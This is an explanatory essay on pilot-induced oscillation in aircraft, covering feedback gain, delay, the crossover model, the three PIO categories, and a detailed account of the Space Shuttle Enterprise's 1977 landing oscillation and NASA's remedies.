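# Pilot-induced oscillation as a precedent for unstable coupling between people and automation

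## How a pilot and an aircraft form one feedback loop

A pilot-induced oscillation (PIO) is a sustained or growing oscillation that arises from the pilot's efforts to control the aircraft. The pilot corrects an error, such as a nose that has dropped too low, but the aircraft responds late or too strongly. The pilot then corrects the other way, and the swings persist or grow. Pilots have had this trouble since the Wright brothers' time. One of the most closely studied cases occurred on 26 January 1960 in an early version of the T-38, a jet trainer. The US National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) opens its account of PIO with the recording from that flight.

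The recording begins with a small, fast pitching oscillation while the pilot was applying no force to the stick. The motion came from the airframe and its stability augmentation system, a device that moves the control surfaces automatically to damp unwanted motion. The pilot switched off the pitch part of that system and took the controls to counter the upset, and a new oscillation of 1.2 cycles per second developed very quickly. Within a cycle or so, the load on the aircraft was swinging between about +5 and −5 g, where 1 g is the acceleration of gravity. The swings then grew gradually to ±8 g, close to the aircraft's design limits. The oscillation ended when the pilot stopped trying to correct the motion and so left the feedback loop.

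The T-38 settled down when the augmentation was off and nobody was correcting its motion, so the airframe was stable by itself. A pilot with no error to correct has no reason to move the stick back and forth. The instability arose only when the pilot and the aircraft were responding to each other.

"Pilot-induced" is an awkward name for such an instability, and the National Research Council committee preferred "aircraft-pilot coupling", partly because the older term suggests that the pilot is to blame. The committee judged that most severe events result from deficiencies in the design of the aircraft, especially its flight control system. An analyst can often find, after the fact, a sequence of stick movements that would have avoided the event, but a pilot can rarely identify and carry out that sequence in real time. The committee also wanted a term that covered unwanted interactions in which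 the aircraft diverges in one direction without oscillating. For the oscillatory kind, it kept the abbreviation PIO but spelled it out as "pilot-involved oscillation".

The old name, pilot-induced oscillation (PIO), has some justification, because an aircraft ordinarily remains stable under its flight control system alone and oscillates only when a pilot tries to control it. For this reason, investigators have often listed pilot error as the cause. But the same stick movements would do no harm on an aircraft with a quicker response, and designers can change the aircraft far more easily than anyone can change human reaction time. Engineers have kept using the old term, as in the title of Klyde's (2022) dissertation at Delft University of Technology, *Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Control Surface Rate Limiting*. A workable division is to use PIO for the oscillation, without implying blame,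 and aircraft-pilot coupling for the wider class that includes divergences.

### Feedback, gain and delay

In a feedback loop, the result of an action changes the information that guides the next action. For example, a pilot sees that the nose is two degrees lower than it should be, and this difference is the error. The pilot pulls the stick, the control surface at the tail moves, and the nose rises. The pilot then sees a smaller error and adjusts the stick again, and the cycle repeats.

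In this loop, the pilot experiences the effective aircraft, meaning the airframe together with its flight control system. The distinction between airframe and effective aircraft matters most under fly-by-wire control, in which computers turn the pilot's electrical commands into movements of the control surfaces. Changing the software can make the same airframe feel like a different aircraft. The National Research Council noted in 1997 that almost every aircraft with partial or total fly-by-wire control had gone through at least one coupling event during its development.

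Gain is the size of a response relative to its input. A pilot who moves the stick two centimetres for each degree of error has twice the gain of a pilot who moves it one centimetre. The gain around the whole loop is the pilot's gain multiplied by the aircraft's, so a more sensitive aircraft raises it just as a more forceful pilot does. High gain gives tight control because even a small error produces a large correction.

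Delay limits how much gain is useful. Each correction responds to what the pilot saw a moment earlier. That hardly matters when the nose is drifting slowly, but when it is swinging fast, the correction may take effect only after the nose has passed the intended position, and then it pushes the nose further out on the other side. Engineers express this as phase lag, the angle by which an oscillating output trails its input, where a full cycle is 360°. A fixed delay produces more phase lag when the oscillation is faster. A 0.3-second delay produces 17° of phase lag at 1 radian per second (one cycle in 6.3 seconds) and 86° at 5 radians per second (one cycle in about 1.3 seconds).

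At a lag of 180°, the correction arrives half a cycle late and has in effect changed sign, so the pilot's pull reaches the aircraft when a push is needed. The danger depends on the gain around the loop at that frequency. If the gain is below one, the disturbance shrinks with each trip around the loop and the oscillation dies away. If it is exactly one, the oscillation continues at a constant size, a condition called neutral stability. If it is above one, the oscillation grows.

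Stability margins measure how far a loop is from this point. The gain margin is the factor by which the gain could rise before the loop oscillates. The phase margin is the additional phase lag that would have the same effect. Engineers read the phase margin at the crossover frequency, where the loop's total gain equals one. This frequency also measures how tightly the pilot is controlling the aircraft, since the pilot can suppress errors that vary more slowly but can do little about faster ones.

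### The crossover model

Pilots respond differently to different aircraft. In the crossover model, which engineers associate mainly with the American control engineer Duane McRuer, the pilot adjusts to the aircraft until the two together behave like an integrator with a delay. An integrator's output accumulates its input over time, so a constant error produces a steadily growing correction.

What the pilot has to contribute depends on the aircraft. If a steady stick deflection makes the nose rotate at a steady rate, the aircraft already integrates, and the pilot need only move the stick in proportion to the error. A sluggish aircraft, in which the stick commands an angular acceleration, integrates twice. The pilot must then anticipate, responding to how fast the error is changing as well as to its size. And if attitude follows the stick directly, the pilot has to supply the integration by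 building up the correction gradually. The pilot's behaviour differs in each case, but the product of pilot and aircraft comes out nearly the same:

Y_p(s) · Y_c(s) ≈ ω_c · e^(−τs) / s

Here Y_p and Y_c are the transfer functions of the pilot and the aircraft, which give the ratio of output to input at each frequency. The factor 1/s stands for integration and e^(−τs) for a delay of τ seconds. The delay includes the pilot's reaction time, the lags of the pilot's muscles, and the fast dynamics of the effective aircraft. The crossover frequency is ω_c.

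The phase margin follows in two steps. At a frequency ω the gain of this expression is ω_c/ω, which equals one when ω = ω_c, as it should. The phase lag is 90° from the integration plus ω·τ from the delay (ω·τ comes out in radians, and one radian is about 57°). At crossover the total lag is therefore 90° + ω_c·τ, and what is left before 180° is the phase margin:

phase margin = 90° − ω_c·τ

The National Research Council calls the model one of the simplest and perhaps most profound in the field, because the integrator form is also the basic rule of thumb for designing inanimate controllers. An integrator gives high gain against slow errors and low gain against fast ones, and it leaves room for 90° of phase lag from delay before the loop becomes unstable. The pilot faces a dilemma because tighter control requires a larger ω_c, and at a larger ω_c each tenth of a second of delay adds more phase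 lag.

Suppose a pilot is controlling fairly tightly, at ω_c = 3.5 radians per second, and the total delay is τ = 0.3 seconds. Then ω_c·τ = 1.05 radians, or 60°, and the phase margin is about 30°. The lag reaches 180° at π/(2τ), which is 5.2 radians per second. The gain there is 3.5/5.2, or about 0.67, so the gain could rise by a factor of 1.5 before the loop became neutrally stable. Skilled pilots doing precise work routinely fly with margins about this small. The National Research Council gives a gain margin of about 1.5 and a phase margin of perhaps 25° for an attentive pilot in a demanding task.

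Adding 0.2 seconds of delay somewhere in the loop, while the pilot continues as before, raises ω_c·τ to 1.75 radians, or 100°, and reduces the phase margin to about −10°, so the oscillation grows. The table also shows two neighbouring cases. Its last column comes from solving the closed-loop equation, s + ω_c·e^(−τs) = 0, for the rate at which a swing grows or decays.

| Crossover frequency (rad/s) | Total delay (s) | Phase margin | Size of a swing one cycle later |
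|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.30 | about 30° | about 27% of what it was |
| 3.5 | 0.45 | about 0° | unchanged |
| 3.5 | 0.50 | about −10° | about 135% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | about 33° | about 22% |

An extra 0.15 seconds of delay uses up the whole margin. With the extra 0.2 seconds, each cycle lasts about 1.9 seconds and the swings double in size about every 4.5 seconds. The last row shows the same slow aircraft with a more relaxed pilot. Reducing the crossover frequency from 3.5 to 2 radians per second restores a healthy margin, but errors persist longer. The T-38 pilot took this remedy to its extreme by leaving the loop, which amounts to reducing the pilot's gain to zero.

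### When the pilot moves in step with the oscillation

The pilot's behaviour in the worked example is compensatory, meaning that the pilot watches the error and responds to it, so the full reaction time delays each correction. In pursuit behaviour, the pilot also sees the target and the aircraft's motion separately and can follow the target directly. In precognitive behaviour, a pilot who knows the aircraft well makes a practised, correctly timed movement with little or no reliance on feedback.

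The precognitive mode applies to a fully developed PIO because the motion is regular, nearly sinusoidal, and therefore easy to predict. The pilot's stick movements synchronise with the motion, which in effect removes the reaction delay. Engineers call this synchronous behaviour and model the pilot as a pure gain. The National Research Council considered this the most valuable pilot model for fully developed oscillations, and by far the simplest. The pilot's behaviour may be compensatory when a PIO begins and become synchronous as it develops.

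A pilot who reacts without delay can still be caught in an oscillation, because the aircraft's attitude lags behind the stick, and at some frequency this lag alone reaches 180°. The oscillation settles near that frequency, which is usually higher than in the compensatory case. For an aircraft that moves as a rigid body, the National Research Council gives typical frequencies of 2 to 5 radians per second for compensatory oscillations and 4 to 10 for synchronous ones. A faster compensatory type, at 10 to 20, involves the pilot's neuromuscular system. The T-38 oscillated at 7.4 radians per second, within the synchronous range.

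A pure-gain pilot adds no lag, so it also isolates what the aircraft contributes. Test pilots flew two configurations that were almost identical except for their phase lag at high frequencies. With a pure-gain pilot, the better one reaches neutral stability at 6.17 radians per second and the worse one at 3.54, so the National Research Council calculated that the better aircraft allowed about 1.75 times the closed-loop performance. The pilots' opinions differed by more than that. On the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 for excellent to 10 for uncontrollable, they rated the better configuration 2, 2 and 3, and the worse one 8, 10 and 8. The worse one also produced several PIOs in flight. Three ratings for each configuration is a small sample, but the two sets are far apart.

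### Three categories of oscillation

So far the aircraft has behaved linearly, with twice the input producing twice the response, and its properties have stayed constant. Many of the worst cases break one or both assumptions. McRuer (1995), in *Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Human Dynamic Behavior*, a survey for NASA, proposed a set of categories that rests on the theory of pilot behaviour, and Klyde, McRuer and Myers (1995), in *Unified Pilot-Induced Oscillation Theory*, refined it for the US Air Force. The National Research Council adopted a scheme of three:

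- **Category I.** Pilot and aircraft are both essentially linear, and neither changes during the event. The worked example above belongs here. Excessive lag is one main cause and unsuitable aircraft gain is the other, more often too much sensitivity than too little.
- **Category II.** The aircraft is linear except that a control surface reaches a limit on its position or on its speed of movement. A speed limit of this kind, or rate limit, adds phase lag that depends on the size of the pilot's input.
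- **Category III.** The dynamics of the aircraft, or the behaviour of the pilot, change during the event. The cause may be a change of mode in the flight control system, a change in aerodynamic configuration or engine power, or a shift in what the pilot is attending to. An analyst needs at least two descriptions of the loop, one for before the transition and one for after.

The T-38 event falls in Category III. It also involved a bobweight, a mass in the control linkage that adds to the stick force as the aircraft pulls more g. In a violent pitching oscillation, the bobweight applies force to the stick in time with the motion, creating a feedback path that bypasses the pilot's eyes. Engineers later tried and failed to reproduce the event in a simulator with a stationary cockpit. The National Research Council found this unsurprising because the bobweight effect depends on cockpit motion.

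In practice the categories differ most in how much warning they give. A pilot can often bring on a Category I oscillation deliberately by raising gain and stop it by relaxing, although a landing or another tight constraint may rule out relaxing. Categories II and III can begin abruptly. Test pilots speak of a cliff, where an aircraft that was easy to control is in a violent oscillation moments later. Unlike a linear loop, a loop containing a limit or a mode change can do this in response to a slightly larger stick movement, because the larger movement alters the lag or the gain itself. In 1997 engineers had several criteria for predicting Category I, though none was sufficient alone, and the National Research Council found no validated criteria for Categories II and III or for divergences. The categories have lasted, and a whole part of Klyde's 2022 dissertation covers ways to mitigate Category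 II.

### Task, dynamics and trigger

A severe pilot-induced oscillation requires a pilot engaged in a highly demanding task, an effective aircraft with less than ideal dynamics, and a trigger. Pilots usually fly with practised, discrete commands, and few tasks require continuous, full-attention correction of small errors. An aircraft's poor dynamics can therefore go unnoticed for many flights.

Members of the committee saw this in a modified Learjet with adjustable flight characteristics. The pilot lined up 300 feet to one side of the runway and, at a height of about 150 feet, had to manoeuvre aggressively to land in the normal touchdown zone. With the usual control system, this was easy. The system was then altered to imitate slower actuators, the devices that move the control surfaces. The aircraft flew normally until the sideways manoeuvre began, when the control surfaces could not keep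 up with the pilot's commands. The aircraft began to oscillate close to the ground, and the instructor broke off the landing. On a later approach with the same slow actuators, the National Research Council reports, the forewarned pilot changed technique and avoided the problem. In this demonstration, the oscillation occurred only when an aggressive manoeuvre was combined with slow actuators, but a handful of approaches cannot show how often such events happen.

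A trigger is an event that suddenly creates a mismatch between how the pilot controls the aircraft and how it responds. Some triggers come from outside, such as turbulence, ice on the wings, or the threat of a collision that forces large, urgent inputs. Others arise in the aircraft, such as a failed actuator, an autopilot that disconnects while the aircraft is out of trim, or a control system that changes mode without the pilot's knowledge. A loose pilot's seat has also triggered an oscillation by altering the accelerations the pilot felt. Triggers can also come from the pilot, since stress raises pilot gain, and a pilot who concentrates on only one cue may briefly raise it too far. One trigger can lead to another, as when a near collision alarms the pilot and the alarm raises pilot gain.

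Pilots new to an aircraft commonly produce small oscillations while they learn how it responds, and these are not always a sign of danger. During testing of the Saab J-35, a Swedish fighter, in 1960, there were 15 oscillation incidents, and in 7 of them the pilot was flying the type for the first time. Pilots usually respond first by releasing the stick so the aircraft can steady itself, and with practice they stop causing the oscillations. The National Research Council also considers the "bobble" normal, which is a small, damped oscillation that follows a brief excess of pilot gain.

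A severe PIO can look similar at the start, but practice does not remove it. It can happen even when the pilot knows the aircraft and the task very well, because the task suddenly requires more precision or force than the loop can deliver. Close to the ground or to another aircraft, the pilot may also be unable to let go of the controls. Inexperience is only part of the explanation even for the ordinary cases, since 8 of the 15 J-35 incidents happened to pilots who had flown the type before.

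### Old habits after a change, and the limits of the model

The crossover model assumes that the pilot has finished adjusting. This assumption fails for a while after a sudden change in the effective aircraft, because the pilot keeps using the control strategy that suited the old dynamics. The committee calls this "post-transition retention of pre-transition behavior".

Suppose a change of mode doubles the aircraft's sensitivity in the healthy loop from the worked example, which has a crossover frequency of 3.5 radians per second and a delay of 0.3 seconds. If the pilot keeps the old gain out of habit, the crossover frequency doubles to 7 radians per second and the phase margin falls from +30° to −30°, which makes the loop unstable. Halving the stick movements would restore the original margin, but the pilot needs time to discover this, and the only evidence available is that the aircraft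 has begun to swing.

The same difficulty is more acute when a pilot takes over from an autopilot, because the autopilot can mask a change in the aircraft until it disconnects. The National Research Council cites the ATR 72, a twin-propeller airliner, that crashed at Roselawn, Indiana (the committee wrote Illinois), on 31 October 1994. Severe icing is thought to have degraded roll control while the autopilot was flying and masking the loss. When the autopilot disconnected, the pilots had to control the aircraft without an accurate picture of how it would behave, and they never regained stable flight.

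The crossover model does not describe these first moments. It is accurate in a limited band of frequencies around crossover, for a trained and motivated pilot in a well-defined task, once behaviour has settled. It remains useful within those limits, and Klyde still reports crossover frequency among the flight-test results of 2022. More elaborate models also have gaps. The optimal control model, for example, represents the pilot as making the best possible trade-off between error and effort, so it cannot reproduce the onset of an instability that no optimal pilot would allow. Klyde and colleagues wrote that prediction is generally hard because human pilots adapt. It is even harder if the aircraft's controller is adapting at the same time.

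Pilots also differ, and one may fly without incident in conditions that would lead another into an accident. A model fitted to typical behaviour therefore cannot be used to show that an aircraft is safe for everyone who will fly it. The most serious gap, however, was in the evidence about how a PIO begins after the aircraft's dynamics change. Pilot models did well on fully developed oscillations, but the National Research Council judged them weakest on this phase and found too few experimental data on it to build better ones.

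## The Space Shuttle Enterprise, 1977: delay, rate limits and a demanding landing

The Space Shuttle *Enterprise* was a fly-by-wire glider that NASA used to test the last few minutes of a return from orbit. A modified Boeing 747 carried it up and released it, and its crew glided down to Edwards Air Force Base in California. The first four free flights ended on a dry lakebed without incident. Smith (1981), in *Analysis of a Longitudinal Pilot-Induced Oscillation Experienced on the Approach and Landing*, reports that the pilots thought it handled well and rated pitch control at about 2 on the Cooper-Harper scale. On the fifth flight, on 26 October 1977, the pilot attempted a precision landing on a concrete runway 15,000 feet (4,570 metres) long, and the vehicle began to oscillate just above the ground.

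### Free flight 5

The oscillation began when the pilot tried to control the vehicle's sink rate, its speed of descent. A glider's descent near the ground is controlled mainly by raising or lowering the nose, so the pilot made pitch inputs with the hand controller, a small stick. By Smith's figures, the pilot moved the stick back and forth about once every two seconds (0.5 hertz), through more than 20° from end to end. The pitch rate swung by about 7° per second from peak to peak, and the swings neither grew nor died away.

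*Enterprise* had no tailplane, so hinged surfaces along the back of the wing, called elevons, controlled both pitch and roll. The flight computers limited the elevons to 20° per second, and when pitch and roll together needed more than that, pitch had priority. The pilot's pitch inputs were large and quick enough to reach the limit on their own, which left little or no elevon movement for roll.

The company Systems Technology analysed the flight for NASA. Its report, *Analyses of Shuttle Orbiter Approach and Landing Conditions* (Teper, DiMarco and colleagues, 1981), quotes the official account of what followed. The pitch oscillation lasted the final 8 seconds before touchdown. The control system did not respond to some of the pilot's roll inputs, and this appears to have led to very large roll commands just at touchdown. *Enterprise* landed softly with its wings level, skipped back into the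 air and rolled to the right. A roll oscillation continued for 4 seconds. The pilot then briefly stopped making roll inputs, and the motion damped out quickly, just before the second touchdown. The left wheel lifted a little, but *Enterprise* stayed on the ground and rolled to a normal stop. Together, the two oscillations lasted more than 12 seconds.

The roll oscillation ended when the pilot stopped correcting it, as the T-38's pitch oscillation had in 1960. Teper and colleagues also found milder pitch oscillations just before touchdown in the recordings of the fourth flight, which had landed on the lakebed.

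### Where the delay came from

The pilot's stick commands passed through the Shuttle's computers before reaching the elevons, and each stage took time. Powers (1984), of NASA's Dryden flight research facility, traces the delay to several sources in *Active Control Technology Experience With the Space Shuttle in the Landing Regime*. The computers read the stick at intervals and then needed time to calculate a command. More delay came from the actuators that moved the elevons and from filters that smoothed the signals and kept the strong automatic feedback from exciting vibrations in the airframe. Powers writes that designers did not fully appreciate the effect of the total delay until much later.

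Estimates of that total differ because engineers measured different parts of the loop in different ways. Smith cites an estimate of up to 0.38 seconds of equivalent delay in the automatic control loop. Teper and colleagues obtained 0.264 seconds by fitting a simple model to how the vehicle's attitude responded to the stick. They compared this with 0.093 seconds for the YF-12, a supersonic jet that had flown the same kind of approach and landing without problems. Apart from a fixed difference in stick sensitivity, the two aircraft responded by nearly the same amount to stick inputs at frequencies up to about 5 radians per second, so the main difference in attitude control was timing. At 4 radians per second, the Shuttle had about 50° more phase lag.

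To calculate how such delays affect the pilot's margin, Smith modelled the pilot as a pure gain and found the gain at which the loop would become neutrally stable. Adding 0.1 seconds of delay to the control loop reduced this critical gain by at least half.

The stick itself made matters worse. Its software had a small dead zone of 1.15° around the centre, and beyond that the command rose faster than the stick angle:

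command = (0.36 + 0.0484·|x|) · x

where x is the stick angle, in degrees, beyond the dead zone. The linear term gave fine control near the centre and the squared term gave full control authority at the extremes. At 5° of stick the command is 2.1 units and at 10° it is 7.0, so moving the stick twice as far more than triples the command. A pilot who meets a growing swing with larger movements thus raises the gain of the loop without intending to. Powers reports that in simulations of the Shuttle there were almost no slowly diverging oscillations. Once one began to diverge, it rapidly led to loss of control.

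Height was even harder to judge than attitude. The elevons of a delta-winged aircraft swing upwards to raise its nose, which pushes the back of the wing down and at first reduces the total lift, so the vehicle sinks briefly before it climbs. Powers, in *Low-Speed Longitudinal Orbiter Flying Qualities*, adds that the Shuttle's cockpit lay near the point about which the vehicle rotated, so the pilot felt no vertical motion until about half a second after a pitch input. The cockpit was also high and had a poor view. According to the test reports that Teper and colleagues cite, the crew of the fifth flight did not know they had a pitch control problem.

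### How a rate limit adds lag

A rate limit has no effect when commands are slow or small enough. Suppose the command to a control surface is a sine wave of amplitude A (in degrees) and frequency ω (in radians per second). The command changes fastest as it passes through zero, at Aω degrees per second. If the rate limit V is higher than Aω, the surface follows the command exactly.

If Aω exceeds V, the surface falls behind the command during the fastest part of the movement. It keeps moving at V to catch up, and it may still be moving upwards after the command has peaked and started down. The surface then moves in the opposite direction to the pilot's command until the two meet, when it reverses.

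With a large enough command, the surface never catches up for more than an instant. It moves at full speed in one direction until it meets the command, then at full speed in the other, so its motion is a triangular wave. The lag of this wave follows from three steps:

1. The surface moves in one direction for half a cycle, which lasts π/ω seconds. It covers πV/ω degrees in that time, so its amplitude is half of this, πV/(2ω).
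2. At the moment it turns round, the surface and the command are at the same angle. The command has already passed its peak of A and has fallen to πV/(2ω).
3. A sine wave that has gone an angle φ past its peak has fallen to A·cos φ. Setting this equal to πV/(2ω) gives the lag.

φ = arccos( πV / (2Aω) )

The formula holds when the ratio in brackets is below about 0.84. Above that value, the command is changing more slowly than V when the surface catches up with it, so the surface can follow it for part of the cycle and its motion is no longer a pure triangle wave. With the Shuttle's limit of V = 20° per second, a command of A = 15° at ω = 3.5 radians per second gives a ratio of 0.60 and a lag of about 53°. At that frequency, the lag is equivalent to 0.27 seconds of added delay, about as much as Teper and colleagues found in the whole attitude response without rate limiting.

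| Amplitude of command | Amplitude of surface | Added phase lag | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 5° | none | none |
| 12° | 9° | 42° | 0.21 s |
| 15° | 9° | 53° | 0.27 s |
| 20° | 9° | 63° | 0.32 s |

All four rows use the same limit and frequency, and only the size of the command changes. A rate limit can therefore surprise a pilot, because an aircraft that responded promptly to small corrections responds late to the large ones the pilot makes when something is already going wrong. In many older aircraft the pilot could feel through the stick that an actuator had reached its maximum speed, but an ordinary fly-by-wire stick gives no such warning.

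In the crossover model, 53° of extra lag destabilises a loop with a healthy phase margin of 30°. Saturation partly offsets this by lowering the loop's gain, since the surface moves only 9° for a command of 15°. The gain falls further as the commands grow, so the oscillation may settle at a constant size instead of growing without limit. The pitch swings of *Enterprise* were roughly like this.

The formula describes a simple limiter, but the Shuttle's actuator loop had its own feedback, which Smith's calculation included. With stick inputs of 5°, the system behaved linearly. With 10°, it began to saturate at about 3.5 radians per second, close to the frequency of the oscillation in flight, and with 15°, it began to saturate at about 2 radians per second. Saturation added about 50° of phase lag to the pitch-rate response and, at the largest inputs, about 70° to the attitude response.

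### Whether the rate limit caused the oscillation

Smith treated rate limiting and delay as joint causes, but Teper and colleagues concluded that rate limiting played little or no role in the pitch oscillation. Their linear analysis left out the rate limit and modeled the pilot as closing two loops at once, an inner one that controlled attitude and an outer one that controlled height by adjusting the attitude. The flight recordings contain two oscillations that correspond to these loops, one in attitude at 3.4 radians per second and one in height at 1.9. The model became neutrally stable at nearly the same two frequencies.

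The model also explains why the pilot might have found the oscillation hard to escape. To control height more tightly, the pilot first has to control attitude more tightly. In the Shuttle, this led into a narrow region where both loops were close to instability and the range of stable gains in the height loop was only about 1.2 decibels, or roughly 15%. Reacting slightly more strongly to height errors would destabilise the height loop, and reacting slightly less strongly would destabilise the attitude loop. The pilot could leave this region only by relaxing control of height and attitude together, in the right proportion. In the YF-12, a pilot could control height at least as well with only moderate control of attitude, and so had no reason to enter such a region.

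Smith's own figures offer some support for the linear account. At the observed frequencies, elevons moving constantly at 20° per second would have swept through 18° to 20° on each stroke, but Smith gives their average travel as about 15°, so they were probably at their rate limit for only part of each cycle. However, Teper and colleagues found in a simulator that improved versions of the control system lost much of their benefit when the elevons could move at only 20° to 26° per second.

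Delay and a demanding task were probably enough to start the pitch oscillation, with rate limiting adding lag once the inputs had grown. If so, the event began as a Category I oscillation and became at least partly Category II. Nobody disputes the role of rate limiting in roll, where pitch commands had used up the elevon speed needed for roll control.

### What the ground simulators missed

According to Powers, the designers' strictest requirements for the Shuttle's control system called for a gain margin of 6 decibels (a factor of two), a phase margin of 30° and good pilot ratings in real-time simulation. They tested these requirements across wide uncertainties in the aerodynamics. But the margin of the automatic loop does not show how much margin remains when a pilot closes a second loop around it, and early simulator landings were not demanding enough to reveal much. Smith does mention,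 though, that simulator studies run alongside the flight tests had shown a tendency towards oscillation.

In 1978 NASA tried to reproduce the oscillation in one of its best ground simulators, the Flight Simulator for Advanced Aircraft, which had a moving cockpit and a television picture of a model runway. Powers (1984), in *Space Shuttle Pilot-Induced-Oscillation Research Testing*, compares the results with those from later simulators. Pilots rated the tendency to oscillate from 1 to 6. A rating of 1 meant no undesirable motion, 3 meant motion the pilot could stop only with more effort or by sacrificing the task, and 4 meant a sustained oscillation. In ordinary landings on the ground simulator, most ratings showed no problem.

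This meant that either the mathematical model of the Shuttle was wrong, or it was right but the ground simulator failed to make pilots behave as they would in flight. NASA tested which was true with the Total In-Flight Simulator, an aircraft whose computers could make it move like another aircraft. The pilot saw a real runway and felt realistic motion, while a safety pilot stood by to take over. Using the predicted model of the Shuttle, this aircraft reproduced the tendency to oscillate seen in 1977, and pilots reported undesirable motions in many of the landings. The model had been adequate, and the ground simulator had not produced the pilot behaviour that led to the oscillation.

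A different task partly closed the gap between the ground and in-flight simulators. Pilots flew in close formation behind another aircraft, as if refuelling in the air, and tried to hold their position tightly. The ratings agreed well, at around 3 in both simulators. So the ground simulator could reveal the problem if the task forced the pilot to make continuous, precise corrections.

Better motion in the ground simulator did not remove the difference between simulated and in-flight landings. In 1979 and 1980 NASA used the Vertical Motion Simulator, whose cockpit could travel 9 metres up or down from its centre. The researchers also made the landing much harder than a real one was likely to be. At a height of 100 feet the pilot had to start correcting a sideways offset of about 150 feet, and then met a vertical gust at about 50 feet. The in-flight simulator still gave noticeably worse oscillation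 ratings. The average Cooper-Harper ratings from the two simulators were within half a point of each other, which could have hidden the problem. But the pilots' comments showed that their ratings in the ground simulator mainly reflected concern with the flight path, while in the air they were also worried about oscillation.

Powers concluded that flight was the only reliable way to evaluate the landing of an aircraft with such tendencies, and that even in flight the testers had to add an artificial task. Simple simulators remained useful for developing fixes. Engineers used one without motion, adjusting the time allowed and the distance to a target until the pilot and the model oscillated at the frequencies recorded on free flight 5. They could then reproduce the problem repeatedly and compare control systems. This method needed flight data from an oscillation that had already happened, so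 it could not have predicted the first one.

### Delay and difficulty in the F-8 experiments

In another set of flights, before the Vertical Motion Simulator tests, NASA varied the delay and the difficulty of the landing separately. It used an F-8, a single-seat fighter converted to digital fly-by-wire control, and added delays of different lengths between the pilot's input and the aircraft's response. The approaches imitated the Shuttle's, with a steep glide followed by a shallow one, but the steep part was only about half as steep as the Shuttle's. The pilot could press a button to remove the added delay if the aircraft became hard to control.

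In the easy version, the pilot flew straight in and landed anywhere on a runway 300 feet wide and 15,000 feet long. In the hard version, the pilot approached in line with the edge of the runway, began moving across to the centreline at a height of 100 feet, and tried to touch down at the 5,000-foot marker.

With about 0.2 seconds of delay, similar to the Shuttle's, the pilots' ratings depended heavily on the difficulty of the task. Delay made the handling considerably worse in the hard landing, which most closely matched the conditions of free flight 5. Ratings for formation flying fell between those for the two landings. Powers also reports that a separate study of fighter aircraft gave essentially the same results for an approach and landing as the F-8 tests did for the hard landing. The US military later included the findings on delay in its specifications.

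The crossover model explains this interaction, because the same delay reduces phase margin more when the pilot controls more tightly. As an illustration, an extra 0.2 seconds of delay reduces phase margin by 17° at a crossover frequency of 1.5 radians per second and by 40° at 3.5. In the earlier landings on the lakebed, the pilots of *Enterprise* had little reason to control the vehicle tightly.

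The F-8 tests were more realistic than any simulator because the pilot was alone in the aircraft and really was close to the ground. Powers notes that this also made the tests high-risk.

### A filter that lowers the stick gain

The obvious remedy was to remove the delay, but NASA wanted something that did not require a major redesign of the control system. A simple filter that weakened fast stick movements would not do, because a linear filter of this kind adds phase lag of its own. Smith and Edwards (1980), in *Design of a Nonlinear Adaptive Filter for Suppression of Shuttle Pilot-Induced Oscillation*, instead proposed a filter that changes the sensitivity of the stick while leaving the timing of the signal almost untouched. (Another approach corrects the phase of the command before it reaches the actuator, as Alcalá, Gordillo and Aracil, in *Phase compensation design for prevention of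 PIO due to actuator rate saturation*, propose.)

The filter first estimates the frequency at which the pilot is moving the stick back and forth. For a sine wave of amplitude a and frequency ω, the root-mean-square value, a kind of average size, is a/√2, and that of its rate of change is aω/√2. Dividing the second by the first cancels the amplitude and leaves the frequency. The method suits a developing PIO because the pilot's inputs are then nearly sinusoidal.

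As the estimated frequency rises, the filter reduces the squared term in the stick formula:

command = (0.36 + 0.0484·k·|x|) · x

Normally k is 1. As the pilot's inputs approach the PIO frequency, the filter lowers k to a minimum of −0.15, which makes the stick almost linear. The filter changes only the squared term because, according to its patent, *Apparatus for damping operator induced oscillations of a controlled system*, the linear term provides sensitivity to small inputs. In a computer simulation with stick movements at 3 radians per second, the filter reduced the command to 75% of its normal value for a 5° input, 43% for a 10° input and 28% for a 17° input.

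Smith and Edwards then tested the filter in a closed loop with a pilot model of constant gain. The filter roughly doubled the gain margin, and at higher gains the oscillations stayed within bounds instead of diverging. A human pilot, however, may notice that the stick has become less sensitive and move it further, which would undo the effect. Engineers therefore tuned the filter's speed by experiment. Powers reports that the estimate took 2 to 3 seconds, so that the stick gain changed faster than pilots could adapt but not so abruptly that they noticed.

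If the stick had been still, the filter needed about three cycles, or about 6 seconds at 3 radians per second, to approach its full effect, and the pitch oscillation of *Enterprise* had lasted only 8 seconds before touchdown. But when Smith and Edwards fed the recorded stick movements from free flight 5 into the filter, it reached full suppression at about the start of the oscillation, because the pilot had already been moving the stick actively during the approach. The replay could not show how the pilot would have reacted to the weaker commands.

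The filter also weakened some inputs unrelated to oscillation. When a pilot suddenly moved the stick by 10° and held it there, the command was at first 3.7 units instead of 7.0, and it was still just under 6 after 4 seconds. Smith and Edwards saw this as an advantage because it reduced rate limiting after large inputs. But a pilot who needed a large pitch change close to the ground would at first get only about half the usual response.

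The evidence from pilots was mixed. In the in-flight simulator, the filter reduced the Shuttle's tendency to oscillate in demanding landings. Teper and colleagues tried it briefly in a simulator without motion, where it improved the pilot's ratings for every control system they tested it with. When they added random gusts, the pilot had reservations about the filter, for reasons that were unclear. The pilot was one of the company's own research engineers, so these results carry limited weight. Powers described the filter as protection against large, dangerous oscillations near the ground and did not claim that it made the Shuttle significantly better to fly.

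NASA fitted it for the first orbital flight in 1981, along with several smaller changes. Engineers doubled the force needed to move the stick, partly so that pilots would notice when they were making inputs of the kind that lead to a PIO. They also changed the priority rule so that pitch and roll interfered less with each other.

### An easier landing

The second remedy was to change the task. On free flight 5, the pilot had been trying to land an unpowered vehicle precisely on a runway. For the orbital flights, NASA based the touchdown on speed rather than a fixed point. The pilot could glide just above the runway until the vehicle slowed to the right speed, then land wherever it was. This removed much of the need for tight control of height, which lowered the pilot's gain without changing the aircraft. Powers placed the new landing task between the easy and hard landings of the F-8 experiments.

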